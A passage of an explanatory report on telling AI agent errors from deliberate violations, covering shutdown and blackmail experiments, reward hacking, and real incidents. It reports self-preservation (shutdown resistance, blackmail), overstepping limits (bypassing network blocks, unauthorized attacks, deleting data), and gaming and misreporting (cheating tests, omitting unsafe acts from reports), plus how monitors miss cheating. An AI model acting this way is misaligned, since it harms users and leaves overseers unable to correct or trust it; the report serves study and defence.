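A person who takes a shortcut to save effort should take it less often when it saves less. Kimi K2 Thinking's use of the workaround followed this pattern, falling smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of faults in the library.

A commenter on Palisade's post, nostalgebraist, also applied this test to the shutdown experiments. The commenter rewrote the prompt as a scoring rule under which the model earned points for solving problems until it received a shutdown notice, and after that only for shutting down. In 100 runs per model, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown and codex-mini did so once. This suggests that the models had been pursuing whatever they took to be the score. But the commenter had also clarified other confusing parts of the task and refined the prompt by trying it on two of the models, so the scoring rule may not explain the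 whole change.

Telling models that shutdown would be permanent gave conflicting results. When the prompt warned that the model would never run again, resistance rose in every model Palisade tested. This is what one would expect from a survival drive, although Schlatter and colleagues thought the models probably recognized the scenario as fictional. Google DeepMind told Gemini that its developers would wipe and replace it, but Gemini still complied in all 1,000 runs because the prompt made the priority clear. Any preference for survival was therefore weak enough for a plain instruction to override.

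Changing one incentive at a time can also hide a cause. In the fundraising experiment, moving the surveillance from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but lowered the rate of warnings once Aditya and Gerson removed several stronger motives.

To learn whether an agent is hiding something, investigators can vary how closely it thinks people are watching or give it a chance to conceal what it did. Investigators let Kimi K2 Thinking choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. A narrow review would have missed the workaround, but the model did not choose one more often after cheating. They concluded that it showed "real laziness, but no substantial evidence of misalignment".

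In Reason's scheme that is still a violation, since the model knew what the user had asked for and did something easier. The post on warning shots lists ten alarming cases with "benign" explanations, and several are violations in the same sense. In one, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive steps because its drive to complete the user's goal outweighed the risks. A company told only that the explanation was benign might rewrite the instructions when it needed to change the model's incentives. The ten cases also can't show how often alarming behavior turns out to be harmless, because they were chosen to illustrate that it can.

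Finding no cover-up proves little if the model overlooked the opportunity for one or recognized the test. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* warns that as models become more aware of their situation, their behavior becomes a less reliable guide to their motives, since a model may behave well only because it knows that researchers are evaluating it. Recognizing a test can also make behavior worse. Lindner and colleagues found that Gemini models sometimes realized which bad action a test was designed to detect and deliberately took it. *Sycophancy towards researchers drives performative* points out that a model told it is unobserved might misbehave more because it is trying to produce the result the researchers seem to expect. A difference between observed and unobserved runs, which is a classic sign of sabotage, could therefore come from eagerness to please.

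Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that has identified what a test measures from one that only detects that the setting looks artificial. Only the first can tailor its behavior to the result. In their fundraising experiment, the model behaved almost identically whether or not it wrote that it might be in a test. This is reassuring, but the comparison can't identify runs in which the model detected a possible test without writing that down.

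Automated detectors also make errors. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a project in which one detector reported a dramatic signal that did not exist and another missed a model's open response to a harmful situation. The researchers found both errors only when they read the transcripts by hand.

### Rerunning the incident and looking inside the model

To resample an incident, investigators choose a point in its record before the harmful action, edit something the agent saw, and run the model from there many times. Suppose an agent deleted a live database after reading an ambiguous configuration file. The investigators could change the file so that it plainly identified the database as live. If the deletions stopped, the agent had probably made a mistake, but if they continued, it probably knew what it was deleting. A slip becomes more likely if the model almost never deletes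 the database again when run from the unedited record.

The number of repetitions matters because a model can respond differently each time. In a project to explain unexpected model behavior, Anthropic measured the effect of each edit over 30 responses. Anthropic's revised diagnosis of the 2026 Claude incidents also drew on resampling.

Editing the original instructions can be just as revealing. Hopman and colleagues studied a scenario in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. The prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that line reduced the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on whether it blackmailed anyone, so someone who read only the reasoning could easily have drawn the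 wrong conclusion about why it did so.

To resample, the developer must have kept the full message history and a copy of the files as they stood, and even those may not be enough if the agent used outside services that have since changed. The edits can also mislead the developer. Rewriting a configuration file to remove all doubt about the database might make the situation look staged, and the agent might hold back for that reason.

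Researchers can also look inside the model for patterns of activity that correspond to an idea, such as "this is forbidden", and then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the behavior changes. Another method tests one step of the model's written reasoning by erasing the information in that step from the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and measuring whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

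Only the developer can examine the internals of most leading models, because outsiders lack access to the parameters. It is also hard to infer from the results what a model knew or intended. One part of a model may produce an action while another represents it as forbidden, so finding that representation does not prove that the model weighed the rule before acting. Investigators also have no cases with a confirmed motive against which to check their interpretations. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper on diagnosing concerning behavior, therefore relies on agreement between independent experiments. It uses the chain of thought to suggest explanations, then tests them by changing the environment.

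### How two collections of real incidents draw the line

Most people who study incidents outside the laboratory have only a transcript or a screenshot, and cannot rerun anything. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 coding sessions, therefore graded the evidence for each cause as direct, contextual or speculative, and allowed the answer "Cannot Determine". Its context loss category covers an agent that contradicts an earlier instruction, whether it forgot the instruction (a lapse) or chose not to consult it (a possible violation), because a transcript often doesn't show which happened.

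METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers only cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. It scores each incident separately for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). When METR first published the catalogue in 2026, 25 of its 44 incidents involved elements of both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

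Keeping the scales separate is useful because people who break rules often hide it without meaning harm. An agent that cheats on a task and then claims to have done it properly scores on both scales, but it may only have wanted to appear successful. METR found that agents routinely overreached or deceived to finish hard tasks or seem to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. Many of the 25 are therefore probably concealed violations.

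The catalogue's entry rule excludes errors, however destructive. An agent that wiped a company's database because it misread a file would not qualify. Neither would an agent whose deliberate sabotage looked like such a mistake, since the user would have no clear evidence of intent. The sources also leave gaps. METR took 18 incidents from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting from a larger set of cheating attempts, and 24 from public documents, nearly all of them published by Anthropic. Companies shared the other two anonymously. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which METR collected the cases, says that participating companies could withhold non-public information or withdraw without any announcement. None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased its records, but an agent that had done so would have been less likely to appear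 in the catalogue.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched much more widely, collecting about 3.4 million posts on X that mentioned AI and a possible problem and included an image or a link to a conversation. One language model, instructed to keep borderline cases, screened the posts and passed 183,420. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, scored those from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot in which an explanation related to scheming was more plausible than mundane ones. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, while posts passing the first screening grew only 1.7-fold.

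Under the scoring prompt, Claude had to assume a "mundane error" whenever it could not decide whether a case was scheming. This rule keeps many false alarms out of the count, but not all 698 incidents are scheming, because the study also counts behavior that is misaligned without being covert. That would include an agent that openly ignores an instruction. Three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, and only one reached 8. In that case, an agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its code.

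This rule is most likely to miss cases in which an agent has a believable excuse, and a capable saboteur would try to have one. A deliberate deletion that looked like a misread path would score below 5 and drop out of the count. So would an ordinary violation if the screenshot didn't show that the agent knew the rule it broke. The method also depends on a user noticing the behavior and posting about it.

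Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the scoring on 52 posts that two experts had also rated. Claude's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, higher than the 0.70 between the experts themselves. But the experts saw the same posts and images as the model, so comparing their ratings could not reveal a deception that left no trace in that material.

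## What prevents AI errors?

AI errors have three main causes, and each needs its own fix. If the specification is unclear, the user has to state the task and its limits more fully. If the environment (the files, tools and connections the agent works with) is faulty, somebody has to repair it. If execution is unreliable, the agent needs checks on its work and ways to undo it.

An AI agent could delete a company's live database for several reasons. The company may have told the agent to clear "the database" when it had two. The test database may have been offline, with its address leading to the live one. Or the agent may have understood everything but typed the wrong address, as it does in one run out of fifty.

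### Unclear specifications

Instructions often leave out things a person would take for granted. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes a two-week trial in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, a chat server and the ability to run commands. The researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It replied repeatedly to messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. The researchers refined the instruction over several days, first asking the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies and eventually restricting it to unread messages.

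After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which includes advice for organizations that test its unreleased models. Every prompt should state which systems are targets, which actions the model may take and which networks it may use. Evaluators should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access".

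The difference matters when the claim is false, as it was in the four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A model that trusts such a prompt may conclude that the real websites it reaches are part of the simulation and therefore acceptable to attack, and even if it realizes the prompt is wrong, it has no instruction to stay offline. The instruction "You should not access the internet" would apply however the evaluators had set up the network.

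In one incident, the fictional target also shared its name with a real website, which made it harder to tell what the exercise covered. Evaluators can avoid this by checking whether anyone already uses the names they invent.

Better wording also has limits, because a model convinced that its surroundings are simulated might decide that it isn't using the real internet. Anthropic therefore also asks evaluators to block internet access by default and to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic doesn't report an experiment comparing the two phrasings. The closest evidence comes from Google DeepMind's shutdown tests, in which Gemini complied every time once the prompt made the priority clear.

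A written scope is also useful after the model has been prompted. Anthropic asks evaluators to give the scope to an automated monitor, which can alert a person and end the exercise if the model goes outside the scope.

### Faulty environments

Anthropic also tells evaluators to confirm that every task is solvable in principle. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for workarounds, which may take them out of scope.

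In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) measured how AI agents respond to ordinary faults, such as a missing or restricted file, a script that lacks a software package it needs, or a website that returns an error. They gave agents simple requests, such as summarizing a file in two sentences, in an isolated computing environment that could simulate these faults. Nobody was attacking the agents or trying to mislead them. For each of the seven faults, the researchers also set up a version of the same task that worked normally. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic in five agent tools.

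A language model then searched the record of each run for 13 kinds of unsafe behavior, including reading unrelated private files, contacting strangers, getting around access restrictions and making false claims. In a check of 260 behaviors, it agreed with human experts on the kind 96.5% of the time and on the severity 89.2%.

Of 2,000 runs with a fault, 1,297 (64.9%) contained at least one unsafe behavior of medium or high severity. Agents left about half of these behaviors out of their final reports to the user, including 41% of those they had carried out successfully.

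The researchers applied the same method to 406 fault-free runs in which the agent completed its task. They found three unsafe behaviors, two of them minor. That is 0.41 harmful steps per 1,000, compared with 66.8 per 1,000 in the runs with faults. The comparison may exaggerate the difference because it leaves out fault-free runs in which the agent failed, but that omission is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 160-fold.

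While the researchers were still setting up the study, they asked one agent to read a file on a researcher's website that wasn't there. The agent looked elsewhere, found the researcher's public code collection and read every text file in it. One file contained a well-known AI safety test, which included requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university administration and campus security.

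The 64.9% figure depends on which faults the researchers chose and how often they ran each one, so it is not a forecast for everyday use. In the main experiments with GPT-5, more than half of the faulted runs involved a missing web page. The definition of unsafe behavior is also broad. When GPT-5 agents lacked permission to read a file, the most common problem was unsafe advice to the user, such as suggesting that they loosen the file's protections.

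In 144 GPT-5 runs with either a missing software package or a partly loaded web page, only ten behaviors of medium or high severity occurred. The wording of the requests may help explain this. Users in the missing-package runs asked whether a script had worked, so an agent could complete the task by reporting that it hadn't. Users in the missing-page runs asked for a dataset's main findings, which an agent could not supply without finding the data. If this explanation is right, telling agents that "I couldn't find it" is an acceptable answer would prevent some of the unsafe behavior, but the study did not test that.

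It did examine two other possible remedies. Giving models more time to think did not reduce the rate of unsafe behavior. Stopping agents after a fixed number of steps looked more promising, because runs with unsafe behavior tended to be longer, but it would also have cut off successful runs. A limit of three steps would have prevented 70% of the meltdowns but cut off half of the successful fault-free runs. A limit of ten would have cut off only 11% of the successful runs, but prevented just 20% of the meltdowns.

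### Were the meltdowns errors or violations?

Jha and colleagues call the meltdowns "accidental" because no adversary was involved, but they may not be errors in Reason's sense. In the transcripts the paper reproduces, agents typically say what they are about to do, so few of their actions look like slips. Whether the rest were mistakes or violations depends on what the agent knew about its limits.

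One transcript shows a fairly clear mistake. An agent looking for a missing dataset received a search engine's web page instead, treated the page's code as the data, and produced a statistical profile of it. The agent reported the analysis as successful, and nothing in the transcript suggests it had noticed the problem.

Another case is closer to a violation. Claude Opus 4.8 was running in a mode that keeps an agent working until it reaches the user's goal. It correctly worked out that the network was blocking a website, and stopped. The mode then prompted it to continue, and it got around the block to look for a dataset that had never existed. It also saved instructions for getting around the block again and did not mention them in its final report.

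Many cases fall between these two. In some runs, a user asked for a value from a protected file on a computer where the agent could give itself administrator rights without a password. The user didn't specify whether the agent should use those rights, but may have wanted it to. An agent that used them may have misjudged what it was allowed to do, or it may have recognized the protection as a limit and ignored it. Rerunning the task with an explicit instruction to leave protected files alone would help distinguish these explanations.

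The distinction between mistakes and violations matters less when somebody can repair the faulty environment, because the repair removes the occasion for both. Anthropic took a similar approach after its models misbehaved on real websites. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude had submitted a sensitive form when it should not have and worked around restrictions on data. The cases had minimal impact. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut live web access for internal evaluations. This prevents a model from submitting a real form whether or not it understands that the form is real.

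Websites go down and files go missing all the time, so nobody can fix every fault in advance. A clear rule about what to do when blocked should help an agent that misjudged its permissions. An agent that knew the limit and ignored it needs different incentives, which may involve fixing training environments that reward cheating.

### Random and consistent errors

Even with a clear task and a working environment, an agent may succeed in one run and fail in the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate this kind of inconsistency from failures that go the same way each time. They use a standard statistical formula:

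error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the model's answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose a shop needs 10 boxes of paper, and two agents each calculate the order four times. Agent A consistently counts a canceled delivery as still owed to a customer, so its orders are too high. Agent B correctly leaves that delivery out, but its arithmetic is erratic.

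| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Orders in four runs | 13, 15, 13, 15 | 7, 15, 7, 15 |
| Average order | 14 | 11 |
| Bias² | 4² = 16 | 1² = 1 |
| Variance | 1 | 16 |
| Total error | 17 | 17 |
| Share of error from variance | 6% | 94% |
| Expected error after averaging four independent runs | 16.25 | 5 |

Both agents have a total expected error of 17. Averaging four independent runs divides the variance by four but doesn't change the bias, so Agent B's expected error falls to 5 while Agent A's barely changes. Agent A needs someone to correct its information about the delivery.

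Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to difficult science questions. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, and bias did not change.

Voting works in a similar way when the answer is a choice rather than a number. Suppose three independent runs vote on which of two databases is the test copy. If each run has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 78% of the time. But if a misleading file name reduces each run's chance to 30%, the majority will be right only about 22% of the time. Voting is then less accurate than a single run, and the agreement between runs may give the user false confidence.

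Repetition is also much easier for answers than for actions. The shop can compare four draft orders before it sends one, but if Agent A places an order in every run, the shop receives 56 boxes. Hägele and colleagues likewise note that agents usually can't reset the world and try again.

That limitation matters because the longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The researchers found this in tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on exam questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent, and sometimes less so, on the hardest ones. The researchers conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

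This result depends partly on the tasks, most of which had a definite right answer. Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training objectives matched what people wanted on these tasks. When an objective is badly specified, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model will pursue the wrong objective more reliably.

Bias and variance also don't correspond to errors and violations. A model that always misreads the same file makes a mistake, but its error is almost all bias. Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed the coding check inconsistently, in only some runs, but those bypasses were violations. A developer can use the formula to judge whether repetition is likely to help, but not to determine what the model knew.

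### False reports of success

An unreliable agent is more dangerous when its user thinks the job is done. In Shapira and colleagues' trial, a researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed a "nuclear" option, resetting its whole email setup, and the researcher agreed. Ash erased the setup and reported that the secret was gone. Ash had lost access to its own mail, but the message was still on the email provider's server, where the agent's owner could see it.

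Several people described the trial as evidence of sabotage by AI agents. Boran (2026) disagrees in *AI agents aren't going rogue, they're just bad at following instructions*, comparing Ash to someone who smashes a filing cabinet because they can't find the shredder. Ash's public post the next day supports her reading. It declared that nuclear options work, as one would expect if Ash believed the deletion had succeeded. An agent trying to hide a failure would have had little reason to draw attention to it.

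Ash made a similar error when another researcher demanded that it forget his name. It removed names from its stored files and said the record was gone, but the names remained in the conversation it was still working from. The trial can't show how common such false reports are, because the participants were trying to make the agents fail and the researchers selected the most instructive cases.

The remedy is to check the result itself rather than rely on the agent's account of it. Someone could have looked for Ash's message on the server, and a program can count the rows in a database after a repair. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of how reliably agents complete long tasks, recommends checking outcomes with a program wherever possible rather than asking another language model to judge them. It also recommends repeating each task at least three times to estimate how much the results vary,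 using a separate environment for each run, and recording every action in full.

A check after the event helps only if someone can still undo the damage. An agent can move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, or work on a copy of a database until a person has reviewed the changes. Backups also need protection from the agent. In the PocketOS case, the command that deleted the live database deleted the backups too.

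An agent should ask before taking a step that nobody can reverse. Ash asked before the reset, presenting it as a drastic option and checking again after the researcher approved it. But the researcher was not Ash's owner. The owner learned of the decision only afterward and had to reinstall the email software by hand. An agent therefore also needs a rule about who can give permission and a way to confirm who is answering. Later in the trial, a researcher changed his display name to the owner's and opened a new private chat with Ash. Ash accepted him as its owner and deleted its own memory files on his instructions.

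## What reduces deliberate rule-breaking by AI?

Better information will not necessarily stop an agent that already knows what its user wants but does something else to get a higher score. This kind of reward hacking is the closest AI counterpart to a human violation, because the agent is trying to raise its score, not to cause harm.

Researchers study deliberate rule-breaking with tasks that no agent can complete honestly. ImpossibleBench is a set of programming problems in which one of the automatic tests expects a wrong answer. Correct code fails that test, so an agent can pass every test only by cheating, for example by writing code that gives the wrong answer in that one case. An honest agent accepts the failure or reports the faulty test.

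### Why instructions may not be enough

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents problems from this set, with instructions not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna still cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Most of these cases were probably violations, because the instructions were hard to misunderstand.

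Some models respond to such instructions more than others. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often two Claude models cheated on impossible tasks.

| Model and task | No instruction about cheating | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview, operating a computer through its screen | 13.3% | 3.8% |
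| Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The instruction roughly halved Mythos Preview's cheating on coding tasks, but the model still cheated in a fifth of cases. Opus 4.6 cheated only slightly less on coding tasks and more often on the other tasks. That increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the instruction helped on those tasks.

Training can also teach a model to disregard an instruction. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom described several ways of cheating to four openly available models and told them not to use any. They then trained the models on coding problems and rewarded solutions that passed the tests, including dishonest ones. All four models learned to cheat under most training settings. Repeating the instruction more firmly would not have changed the fact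 that cheating was rewarded.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a cheat earns 1 point if nobody detects it and costs 1 point if somebody does. If the probability of detection is p, cheating earns an average of (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. Honest work earns 1 point when it succeeds, which happens with probability h, so it earns an average of h. Cheating pays better as long as

1 − 2p > h

The developer therefore needs a detection rate above (1 − h)/2 for honesty to earn more reward than cheating. The last column below shows what happens without the penalty, when a detected cheat earns no reward.

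| Chance that honest work succeeds (h) | Detection rate needed if a detected cheat costs 1 point | Detection rate needed if it earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (impossible task) | Above 50% | Even 100% only makes the two equal |
| 0.3 | Above 35% | Above 70% |
| 0.8 | Above 10% | Above 20% |

Repairing tasks and improving detection therefore support each other. On an impossible task, a monitor needs to catch more than half of cheats, so one that catches 40% is too weak. If the developer repairs the task so that honest work succeeds 30% of the time, the same monitor is enough.

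A developer can also give a model partial credit for reporting that a task is impossible. On an impossible task, a credit of 0.3 points has the same effect as raising h to 0.3. The developer has to give the credit only when the report is correct, or the model will learn to give up on hard tasks it could have solved.

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores well, so a model that tries both approaches will tend to shift toward the one with the higher average score, even if it never does this calculation. The habit may then persist in ordinary use, where there is no scoring.

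Evidence from a serious incident fits the prediction about impossible tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of impossibility, because agents also strayed more often when they worked longer, and unsolved tasks probably keep them working longer.

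### Repairing training environments

In one training task that OpenAI reviewed after the incident, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the code and earned a reward. OpenAI found that similar cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

Anthropic had met similar problems in February 2026, when it discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic changed the training environments and went back to a version of the model saved before it learned these habits.

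By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its training mix for problems such as exploitable rewards, broken tasks and misconfigurations. Each flagged environment had to pass a new review before returning to training. Some flaws still got through, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

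To find out what such environments can do to a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real training environments that a model had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. The resulting model was strongly motivated to score well and willing to do harm in the process. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its isolated environment and attacked other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on building biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

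The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that exploitable training environments can cause serious misbehavior well outside the tasks in which a model learned to cheat. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, where only a minority of environments are flawed. The tests also may not predict how the model would treat real systems, because another language model invented the result of every command in the simulations. Anthropic suspects that its remaining flawed environments contributed to its own incidents, but does not think they were the only cause.

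In a smaller experiment, Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained the open model Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and compared the results with training on a repaired version of the same environment. They measured misalignment with scenarios such as one where the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system. Misalignment rose when models learned to cheat, but not when the researchers had closed the loopholes.

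Like giving British Rail's shunters longer shackles, repair removes the reason for the violation, but it is hard to do completely. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it difficult to ensure every task is solvable as intended. Anthropic says reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. A more capable model can presumably find flaws that its developers missed.

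### Penalizing detected cheating

Lowering a model's score when a monitor detects cheating during training should discourage cheating, much as speed cameras reduce speeding by making a penalty more likely. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it would use more "alignment reward models", which identify unsafe or misaligned behavior and discourage it through the reward.

The monitor has to distinguish cheating from ingenuity. OpenAI notes that developers often want an agent to find hidden efficiencies and shortcuts, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Penalizing honest work by mistake weakens the incentive to be honest. If honest work succeeds 30% of the time and the monitor wrongly penalizes one success in ten, the average reward for honest work falls from 0.30 to 0.24. The detection rate needed to deter cheating then rises from 35% to 38%.

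A monitor may also miss kinds of cheating it was not trained to find. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports experiments in which one model was trained to exploit flawed rewards and another, the auditor, was trained to detect this. Learning to cheat at coding raised the first model's rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training did not reward sycophancy. Learning sycophancy raised its rate of cheating at coding from 4.2% to 28.3%.

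Cheating detection did not carry over as well. An auditor moved between coding and another kind of cheating had an accuracy score of only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Mitigation based on sycophancy still reduced cheating at coding, but only from 61.3% to 48.2%. Developers therefore can't assume that p is the same for every kind of cheat, and a penalty that deters the cheats a monitor recognizes may not deter others.

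Penalties can also teach a model to hide its cheating. Anthropic modified the monitor it runs in higher-risk training environments to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

### Permitting the act during training

Some flaws will survive both repair and monitoring. Inoculation prompting is meant to limit the damage by permitting the model to exploit them during training. The developer adds an instruction that allows or even requests the cheat, then leaves it out when the model is deployed.

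Inoculation prompting is partly a response to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior also behaves badly in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny describe a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models in exploitable coding environments. The models learned to cheat, and then also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Of the remedies the team tested, inoculation prompting prevented this spread most reliably.

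Two teams had developed the method independently and published papers with the same main title in October 2025. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model would normally learn both habits. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. By the same reasoning, a model that has permission to cheat during training should be less likely to become one that breaks rules in general.

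Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reward hacking in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a small model, Qwen-2-7B, on coding solutions that cheated to pass the one visible test, with added instructions asking for such cheating. The model cheated less and wrote correct solutions more often than one trained on the same examples without the instructions. With two of the four wordings, it did better than before training. Irrelevant instructions, such as one not to write in the programming language C#, worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from changing the prompt.

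Inoculation instructions that more strongly encouraged the bad behavior before training generally gave better protection against it. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases, and a fifth gave no useful result because the untrained model did not follow the instructions. Small changes in wording could also weaken the protection. In an experiment on sycophancy, one instruction told the model to behave as if the user's answer was right, and replacing "behave" with "respond" made it much less effective. Inoculation also made two of the six models tested more willing to misbehave when asked.

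Wichers and colleagues trained models only on fixed examples, whereas developers are most concerned about cheating that models discover during reinforcement learning. Later results there are mixed:

- Jose and Stastny found that inoculated models learned to cheat but were about as well aligned in other situations as models that had never learned to.
- *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models cheated in nearly 100% of training attempts with the added instruction, and almost never once the researchers removed it.
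- Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested, according to Jose and Stastny.

Training can keep cheating from spreading to other behavior without stopping the cheating. When Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training models to write insecure code, the models did not become broadly malicious, but they still wrote insecure code. A developer who wants to stop the violation too needs an instruction that describes it, and has to check that the violation stops when the instruction is removed.

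The most serious objection to inoculation is that the misbehavior may return when part of a prompt resembles the training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler in 31% of responses to a question about their name. The researchers inoculated ten models with the training instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which suppressed the behavior in nine. But when they put the instruction back, those nine called themselves Hitler almost every time. Some also did so after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

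These models learned from examples they had not written, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues therefore also trained GPT-4.1 on false answers it had written itself. When the inoculation instruction was repeated, the model then gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the training answers came from another model. Instructions that were opposite or only similar to the inoculation instruction no longer had any effect. However, training on a model's own answers made little difference for Qwen3-32B, so developers can't rely on it to reduce misalignment.

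The objection matters for coding agents because an inoculation prompt can resemble an ordinary request. The one Jose and Stastny used began "Your only goal is to pass the tests", which a hurried programmer might easily type. Developers who use the method should test their models with prompts like those used in training, since a model may look well behaved without them.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a related method that labels training tasks by how the developer will evaluate them. The model is meant to learn how its behavior should change under stricter evaluation, including evaluation stricter than is practical in training. The evidence so far consists of two deliberately small experiments.

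### Training on explicit rules

Developers also train models on written rules of conduct so that good behavior does not depend on each prompt. One approach is to train the model on documents that discuss the rules. Jose and Stastny tested a version of this by replacing the inoculation prompt with about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a legitimate way to find and fix flaws. The model's answers then reflected this view and defended it when challenged.

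The documents nevertheless made the outcome worse. After learning to cheat, these models had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 (higher is worse), compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents or an inoculation prompt. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and bad behavior. In a second experiment, they used documents to create a new association between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences, and this did influence the models as intended.

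Those documents excused cheating rather than forbidding it, and the experiment used only one model. But the result is a reason for caution about rule-based training in general, because a model's ability to state and defend a principle did not predict how later training would affect it. Jose and Stastny also cite work at OpenAI in which the benefits of reading about good behavior often did not last through further training.

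Another approach is to reward the model for following the rules. Anthropic found evidence that adding training environments designed to teach aligned behavior can substantially reduce reward hacking. In a later assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that adding more of these environments also made models less likely to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing the task, as measured on a test kept out of training.

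Differences between models also suggest that training affects how much a written rule influences a model's behavior. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the automatic check had accepted the work. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while every OpenAI model in the study cheated more often than it did when working alone, despite having the same written rule. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

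### How cheating spreads between agents

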